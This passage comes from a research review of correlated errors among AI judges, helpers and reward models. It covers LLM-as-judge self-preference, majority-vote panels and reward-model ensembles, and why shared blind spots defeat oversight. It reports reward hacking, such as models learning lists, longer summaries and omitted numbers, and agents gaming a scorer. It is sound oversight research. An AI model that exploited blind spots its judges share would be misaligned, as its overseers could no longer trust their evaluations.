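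This mechanism would not filter out simple shortcuts, because a capable student can easily represent a rule like "go right" or "sand means camel". Complicated errors that come from the teacher's own limitations are more likely to disappear. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related kind of model. There, the student filters out the teacher's noise, but it is limited by what the teacher can't represent, and it discards things it could have learned in order to match the teacher.

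*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) reports a more favorable result. In an idealized network, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

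A student that can copy its teacher's errors learns them better with more training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most theories assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on what it may fit, or an early end to training. It studies a student from the same model class as its teacher and finds that an intermediate number of pseudolabels works best. Too many can wipe out the gain, as experiments with language models have shown even when the student and teacher differ greatly in capacity. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, likewise found that a student with plenty of data corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues.

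A more capable teacher doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's outputs, could make students more susceptible to spurious correlations. Larger teachers did not reliably produce less biased students. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which distillation improved average accuracy but increased errors on difficult kinds of images.

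### Knowledge the student already has

If the teacher is the problem, one option is to do without its labels and draw out what the student already knows. Some methods look for consistent answers that the model can easily predict from one another. This can work only if the intended concept is already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which an invented person prefers poems that mention the sun, and a model is asked only which of two poems is better. The paper's method did no better than guessing. The CoinRun agent seems to be in the same position, since its internal state apparently doesn't represent the coin.

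Even when a model has the concept, another may be more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most elicitation methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods that had learned from correct answers to easier questions also failed. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself.

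The best recent result for weak-to-strong training comes from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. However, the agents could submit unlimited predictions to be scored against the correct answers, which designers don't have when the teacher is their only source of labels. On a math task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and choosing it raised the score without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to the larger model Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, which was within noise.

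Designers need some correct labels to know whether a student has outgrown its teacher. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds that have the same teacher, student and unlabeled data. After learning from the teacher, the student has a lower error than the teacher in one world (8.25 versus 11.25) and a higher error in the other (4.25 versus 3.25). No analysis of the unlabeled data can distinguish the two worlds, but a limited number of correct labels can, and a larger student doesn't necessarily need more of them.

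## Do AI helpers make the same mistakes as the models they check?

Getting correct labels from people is slow and expensive, so designers often use another AI model instead. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output. Developers use these judges to score tests, supply rewards in training and monitor agents as they work. An agent that asks another model for help relies on the same kind of check, which is useful only where the two models' errors differ.

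### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. One solution is to look only at the questions both get wrong and count how often their answers match. If each question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time.

The error correlation ρ is the same whether two models that are both wrong give the same answer or different ones. The rate at which they agree when both are wrong shows what share of their joint failures are false agreements.

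Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a second measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses the formula for error consistency, which Geirhos's team measured for images, but counts two different wrong answers as disagreement rather than agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although the models nearly agree. CAPA therefore calculates observed agreement as the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities.

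If every question has m options, the agreement expected by chance is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. For two models at 70% and four options, this is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show.

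### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the first measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

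Related models were more likely to make the same errors. On Hugging Face, when two models both answered a question wrong, sharing a company was associated with a 6.6-point higher chance that they gave the same wrong answer, and sharing a base architecture with a 7.6-point higher chance. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they were unrelated. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. On Hugging Face, the rise is smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

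These characteristics explain only part of the variation, so knowing two models' companies and architectures isn't enough to tell whether the models are alike. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

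A designer who picks the most accurate helper therefore gets fewer errors, but the agent may share a larger proportion of them. Picking a helper from another company doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports one comparison based on models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered false agreements only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims.

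Similarity also limits what one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below their teachers, and gained 7.4 points from training on the teachers' labels. They gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers. This link weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy.

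Part of the gain came from knowledge that the student lacked. After learning from the teacher, students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but that even a student trained on correct answers got wrong. A teacher that makes the same errors as the student has no such knowledge to pass on.

### How a shared error inflates a grade

Suppose the correct answer to a question is C, but an agent answers B. A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer itself. If it has the same misunderstanding as the agent, it also arrives at B and marks the agent's answer right. If the grade is used as a reward, training then pushes the agent further towards B.

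The opposite can happen too. When the agent correctly answers C and the judge believes in B, the judge marks a right answer wrong. If the judge accepts exactly the answers it would have given, then

grade − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share that only the agent gets right

In the table's invented example, the judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. It misses 160 of the 400 questions that the weaker model gets wrong and 90 of the 100 that the stronger model gets wrong. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM.

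| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers that the judge marks right | 560 | 790 |
| Wrong answers that the judge marks right | 96 | 54 |
| Grade | 65.6% | 84.4% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 5.6 points and underrates the stronger one by the same amount, so the gap between their scores shrinks from 30 points to about 19. If the judge's errors were independent of the weaker model's, it would instead underrate that model, scoring it at about 51%. Overrating this large is therefore a sign that the two share errors.

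The judge accepts 54% of the stronger model's wrong answers, compared with 24% of the weaker model's, even though it gives the stronger model a low grade. A helper can therefore reject many of a capable agent's good decisions and still confirm more than half of its mistakes.

To simulate AI judges, Kim and colleagues graded other models against the answers of each company's most accurate model. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since a real judge can sometimes recognize a correct answer that it would not have produced.

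Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in free text, and nine AI judges decided whether each answer was right without seeing the solution. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. When the same two models answered the questions as multiple choice, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

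All nine judges gave higher grades to models whose errors were more similar to their own. The relationship was weaker after controlling for the graded models' accuracy, but it remained significant for every judge, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. This experiment can't prove that similarity causes the higher grades, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's abilities.

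Training can cause a helper to share mistakes with the model it checks. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined judge models that grade student models trained on text from a model related to the judge. The judges' bias towards these students averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 19.3% when a model derived from the judge had written it, 8.9% when the writer and judge came from the same series of models, and 2.8% when they came from different series of the same family.

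A similar pattern appears when models check solutions to problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 12 models as solvers and checkers. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family than from other families. Among solvers from other families, checkers accepted more wrong solutions from those whose solutions were more like their own.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

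Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. Many early experiments reported it, but two other explanations were hard to rule out. A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or it may be unsure about a question it got wrong and pick the wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own worse answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad answer from another model. Over 37,448 comparisons, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was a real preference for the judge's own answers, and it tended to be stronger in larger models.

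An agent that needs help can't rely on the 89.6% figure. On general-knowledge questions that one Qwen model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer a 67.6% chance of beating the right one, and another model's wrong answer a chance of about 50%. So even when the wrong answer wasn't its own, it did no better than chance at catching errors on questions it couldn't answer. Its overall record as a judge, which includes the questions it finds easy, would not show this.

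*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar result for medical questions about images. Six models each judged the wrong answers given by all six, with the source of each answer hidden. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was, how persuasive each model's errors were and which question was being answered, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

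Self-preference persists in recent models, although its size depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models graded medical answers, including their own. One GPT judge, Terra, graded every model strictly. It gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A Qwen judge scored its own answers generously but ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers, because they were much weaker than the rest. A designer who used only one of these measures would miss the self-preference in one of the two judges.

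#### Giving the judge the right answer

Giving the judge an answer key is only a partial remedy, because judges don't always follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked judges to grade by the reference. Judges often disregarded the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and instructions to follow it did not solve the problem.

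Ignoring a false reference is sensible in ordinary use. But a judge with a mistaken belief could ignore a correct reference in the same way, and so keep approving the mistake it shares with the agent.

The problem is likely to be worst in specialized work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals body. Their average accuracy on the substance was below 40%, and another model's grades differed substantially from human examiners' grades. The examiners noted that some poor answers looked professional enough to convince a non-expert.

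### A different kind of judge, wrong in the same places

The models in the studies by Kim and Goel are now old, and all of them generate text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer models and a different design, the decision model, which reads a list of grading criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. It might make mistakes on different cases than a language model that reasons before it answers.

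Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used nine sets of human-rated material, including chemistry answers, learners' essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. From each of the seven sets rated on graded scales, they took each decision model's 12 most confident errors and checked the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items.

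The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human label. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

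An agent seldom asks about its most confident errors, but here asking about them would have made little difference. The researchers also simulated a system in which the decision model passes its less confident verdicts to an LLM judge. With the inexpensive judges, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human labels to choose the confidence cutoff.

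The essays were an exception, because the LLM judges repeated the Decider's confident errors on them no more often than expected. But the judges were still wrong about every essay the Decider had confidently got wrong, often giving it an even lower mark. When the Decider's verdict on an essay was wrong, the Google judge was right only 9.4% of the time, so its r in the failure-rate formula was about 91%.

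Some of the shared errors may not be errors. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention, in which case all the judges lacked the same information. Shared training may also explain some of the shared errors, at least for the Decider, whose training code uses a model related to the OpenAI judge to label some of the data.

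### Are the questions simply hard?

Models may fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, half the questions are hard, and the models' errors are independent within each group. Both models are then wrong on 13% of all questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent overall. The error correlation is 0.19, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

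Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for question difficulty. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty mattered and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. The most serious challenge is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which reanalyzed answers from the two leaderboards that Kim's team had used. It applied a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

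Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models err independently, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. They demonstrate this with 40 closely related programs that predict people's incomes. The programs seemed to err independently when analyzed alone, and their shared errors became visible only after the researchers added programs of other kinds. They also prove that a flexible enough description of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

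The leaderboard analysis can also hide shared mistakes because it gives each answer option its own difficulty. If many models choose the same wrong option, the method can treat that option as a tempting one. For HELM, Jo and colleagues say the data can't show whether the similarity between models is real. On Hugging Face, whose models are more varied, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than the type of question, and concluded that some of the similarity is real.

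In CoinRun, which levels count as hard depends on who answers. Every level with a moved coin would count as hard for agents that have only seen the coin at the right-hand end, but a person would find many of those levels easy.

An agent deciding whether to trust a reply doesn't need to know why it and the helper make the same mistake, because r is the same whether the question is hard for everyone or only for related models. The reason matters when choosing a helper. If the mistake comes from shared training, a helper trained differently might catch it, but replacing the helper won't fix the problem if the question is hard for everyone.

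Experiments that hold the question fixed avoid much of this difficulty. Roytburg and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same question, and *Verification Mirage* controlled statistically for the question. Both still found that judges favor their own errors. Hard questions alone can't explain this, although a preference for a familiar style could explain some of it.

#### Errors in the answer key

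Another objection is that a benchmark's official answers are sometimes wrong, which makes two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked six physics benchmarks and found that benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the cases they audited.

Errors in the answer key become a bigger problem as models improve, because they account for more of the mistakes that two models appear to share. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions and the two models err independently. If each model is actually wrong 30% of the time, both answered correctly on about 9% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is wrong only 3% of the time, that share rises to about 92%. Testing whether the strongest models make the same mistakes therefore requires a carefully checked key.

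In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions. They flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared average error by only 5.3%. The models also shared a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

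Later events, rather than an answer key, determine the correct answers to forecasting questions. On 568 such questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Excluding questions whose outcomes might have been in the training data did not lower the correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough.

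Many errors are not shared by every model. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that choosing the best model for each question would remove 54% of the top model's errors. With so many models, some of these successes may be lucky guesses. An agent asking for help also couldn't choose this way, because it doesn't know which answer is correct.

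## Does asking more helpers solve the problem?

An agent that can't rely on one helper could ask several and follow the majority. This works well if the helpers' errors are independent. For example, if each helper gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, the majority of nine helpers is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem, in which a group chooses between two options by majority vote. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members' votes are independent, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and their reliability approaches certainty as they grow.

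Real votes are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a revised theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Larger groups of helpers that share a proxy can lack even that advantage. On a CoinRun level with a moved coin, a helper that has learned to go right is more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, so adding similar helpers makes a wrong majority more likely.

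### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Estimates of the method's reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

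Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Using students from two universities did not prevent this, because the shared faults turned up at both.

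Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single application. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it never works. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

#### Why separate work does not make errors independent

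Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such failures could arise. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

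where p is the average failure rate. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure, so two programmers who never meet will still fail together more often than chance if some inputs are harder than others.

The model also shows what happens as a panel of helpers grows. Suppose that in one case in ten, 60% of helpers are wrong, and in the other cases, 5% are wrong. The agent comes from the same population as the helpers, so it makes the same kinds of mistakes. The table gives the error rate of a majority vote on all cases and on only the cases the agent gets wrong. The second rate is r in the failure-rate formula.

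| Number of helpers | Wrong on all cases | Wrong on the agent's mistakes (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 37% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 39% |
| 9 | 7.3% | 42% |
| 21 | 8.3% | 47% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 57% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the errors on easy cases, but on hard cases, where most helpers are wrong, it makes the wrong answer more likely. Five helpers work best overall, but r rises with each added helper because 57% of the agent's mistakes are on hard cases. A panel can therefore be more accurate than a single helper and still catch fewer of the agent's mistakes.

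### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a correlated panel. To calculate it, we score each judge's verdict on a case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. We assume that these scores have the same variance v for every judge, and let φ be the average error correlation across all pairs of judges.

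The variance of the panel's average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps very little. Twenty-one would be worth 2.38 votes, and a hundred would be worth 2.52. The limit is 1/φ, which is 2.56 here.

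Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula for this effective number describes how much a panel steadies an average, not how often its majority is right. In the earlier table, the average correlation is 0.29, so going from one helper to nine raises the effective number from 1 to 2.7 even though r gets worse.

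### Nine judges worth about two votes

The figures of nine judges and 0.391 come from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The judges were language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets, where every question had labels from 100 people. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. In two of the datasets, based on MNLI and SNLI, the judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the third, AlphaNLI, they had to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

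Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating nine judges with the same error patterns as the real ones and drawing each judge's vote separately.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Accuracy expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
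| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of those. An agent that treated their unanimous verdict as near-certain, as it could if the judges were independent, would be badly overconfident.

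Some of the 51 questions may not have a clear answer. People disagreed a lot about 36 of them, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

To control for difficulty, the simulation also grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer groups. Kohli's measure comes from people, so it avoids a weakness in the analysis by Jo and colleagues, who had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. It could still miss questions that are hard for models but easy for people.

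#### Better ways of counting the votes

If some judges are better than others, a simple majority vote ignores useful information. Kohli therefore tried one method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone and another that gives more weight to judges who did better on questions with known answers. Across the three datasets and a fourth that compares chatbot answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

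A third method weighted judges by how their errors were correlated. It closed about 21% of the gap on the chatbot answers, but on AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. Weighting can reduce the influence of a judge that repeats the others' mistakes, but it can't produce a correct answer when every judge is wrong.

Changing the instructions did not help either. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Reasoning can remove careless mistakes, but judges that reason in similar ways may also reach the same wrong answer.

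#### Would people do better?

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These figures are roughly twice those for the models, but Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each question from the pool of 100 and treating the annotators as interchangeable.

This method probably makes people look better than they are. Someone with an odd reading of the word "possible" would make related mistakes on many questions, but drawing labels separately for each question hides that pattern. The answer key also comes from the same 100 people, so it counts a mistake that most of them make as correct. The comparison suggests that people disagree in more varied ways than these models do, but it can't show whether people have fewer shared blind spots.

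### A panel of 21 that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon, reported a better result from a panel with nearly the same effective number. Language models checked 12,726 product descriptions in four languages, judging whether each description supported a stated detail, contradicted it or left it open. For a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish", for instance, the color silver is correct, black is incorrect and the weight is unknown.

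Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best configuration and 88.0% for the average one. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% on average, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

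#### How the two results fit together

In both studies, the panel beat its average member. On MNLI, Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and the panel 72.0%, so voting removed about 14% of the errors. In the product study, voting removed about 60%. The product study's panel also clearly beat its best judge, while Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge, or did worse.

Both results are possible with a similar average correlation because the average doesn't determine how often most of the judges are wrong on the same question. A majority vote corrects a mistake that five of 21 judges make, but not one that 15 make. The product judges were more accurate to begin with, and most of their errors must have been ones the other judges could outvote. On the language questions, the majority was wrong much more often.

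The product study's answer key is also biased toward the panel. The researchers generated each description to fit a planned label. If a majority of the judges agreed with that label, as happened in 88.9% of cases, the researchers accepted it without human review. An expert then checked a sample of 400 accepted labels and rejected 12. After weighting for how often the judges were unanimous, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong, which is about 2.1% of the whole dataset.

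All of those wrong labels count as correct answers for the panel, so its true accuracy is probably closer to 93%. The best judge's score would change too, depending on whether it had voted with the majority. The panel's 3.1-point lead would disappear only if the best judge had been right in about three-quarters of the cases where the accepted label was wrong. The panel is therefore probably still more accurate than the best judge, but by less than 3.1 points.

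The expert found no errors among 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample, a better record than in Kohli's study. With a sample of that size, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also provides little evidence about unanimous verdicts on harder tasks.

Another practical advantage of a panel is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance which judge is best. Single configurations in the product study ranged from 76.3% to 92.1%, so a designer without correct labels could easily have picked a poor one. But when an agent and its helpers may share a proxy, the average gain matters less than how the panel performs on the cases the agent itself gets wrong.

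### Why averaging leaves the shared part

The same limit applies when helpers give scores instead of votes. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, divides the error in an evaluator's score into bias, which stays with the evaluator, and noise, which changes from one judgment to the next. If k evaluators average their scores, the variances that remain are

noise: σ² / k

bias: τ²[ρ<sub>b</sub> + (1 − ρ<sub>b</sub>) / k]

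where σ² and τ² are the variances of one evaluator's noise and bias, and ρ<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between two evaluators' biases. The noise can shrink towards zero, but the variance of the bias can't fall below τ²ρ<sub>b</sub>.

In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators have biases with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their evaluations reduces the typical size of the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but that of the bias only to 95%. The twelve reduce bias only as much as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.9), or 1.1, evaluators with independent biases would. The 0.9 is an assumed value, and Arbuzov notes that nobody has yet estimated the model's bias parameters from a real panel. Averaging would not reduce a bias that every evaluator has to the same degree.

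Adding evaluators can make a panel more confident without making it less biased. Suppose a plan that moves to the right deserves 5 points out of 10, but all twelve evaluators favor such plans and give it 7 on average. Each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the correct score is two standard deviations below a single evaluator's average. The average of twelve scores varies by only 0.29 points, which puts the correct score about seven standard deviations away. Anyone who used the spread of the scores as the margin of error would almost rule out the correct score, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores alone.

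### Training against a panel

Errors that the helpers share do more harm when an agent trains on the panel's scores, because training rewards the agent for finding whatever the panel overvalues. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. A natural defense is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the others will offset each model's errors.

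Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built groups of five reward models in two ways. In one, they pretrained each model separately, changing only the random seed. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In the other, they started all five from the same pretrained model, so the models differed only in their later training on people's ratings.

The researchers used each kind of reward to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same system. It scored the summaries chosen by a single reward model higher 85.3% of the time, those chosen by a group with shared pretraining 87.3%, and those chosen by a group with separate pretraining 90%. Groups also reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and those with separate pretraining again worked better.

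Neither kind of group ended reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member of a group rewarded:

- A chatbot learned to answer in lists. About half of its answers had this format after training, compared with about 8% of those in the rating data.
- A summarizer doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the original.
- A summarizer trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

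People's ratings showed at most a slight preference for long summaries and copying, and the researchers detected none for lists. Training exaggerated these features until the outputs looked quite unlike anything the reward models had learned from. The reward models could all be wrong in the same direction on such outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty when the five scores differed, but this can't discourage a habit that all five reward models score highly.

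The check on the results had a similar weakness, because the larger reward model had learned from the same ratings as the groups. A second check, using a different language model that had not learned from them, found more reward hacking.

Larger groups would have the same problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as reward models are added, training on their average score approaches the result of training on the reward they share. If their errors cancel out, the shared reward is the intended one, and the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. If the models have a common bias, training approaches the best way to satisfy the biased reward.

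*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. A language model learned to solve school math problems from other models' judgments, without access to the correct answers. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, and accuracy improved at first. Later in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

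## What can be learned about shared errors without knowing the right answers?

In the experiment on school math problems, the researchers could see accuracy falling because they had the correct answers. A designer who relies on AI judges often has only their scores. The scores show where the judges disagree, but an error they all make causes no disagreement.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such an error. They treat each score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's error. Now take any amount h, which may differ from one answer to the next, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

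score = quality + error = (quality + h) + (error − h)

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from the scores. In the invented example below, three judges score two plans for a CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge.

| | Go right | Jump to the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5 |
| World A: true quality | 7 | 4 |
| World A: errors | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
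| World B: true quality | 5 | 6 |
| World B: errors | +1, +2, +3 | −3, −2, −1 |

The judges disagree equally in both worlds, but their errors cancel out only in world A, where the panel picks the better plan. In world B, every judge overrates going right and underrates the jump, so the panel picks the worse plan.

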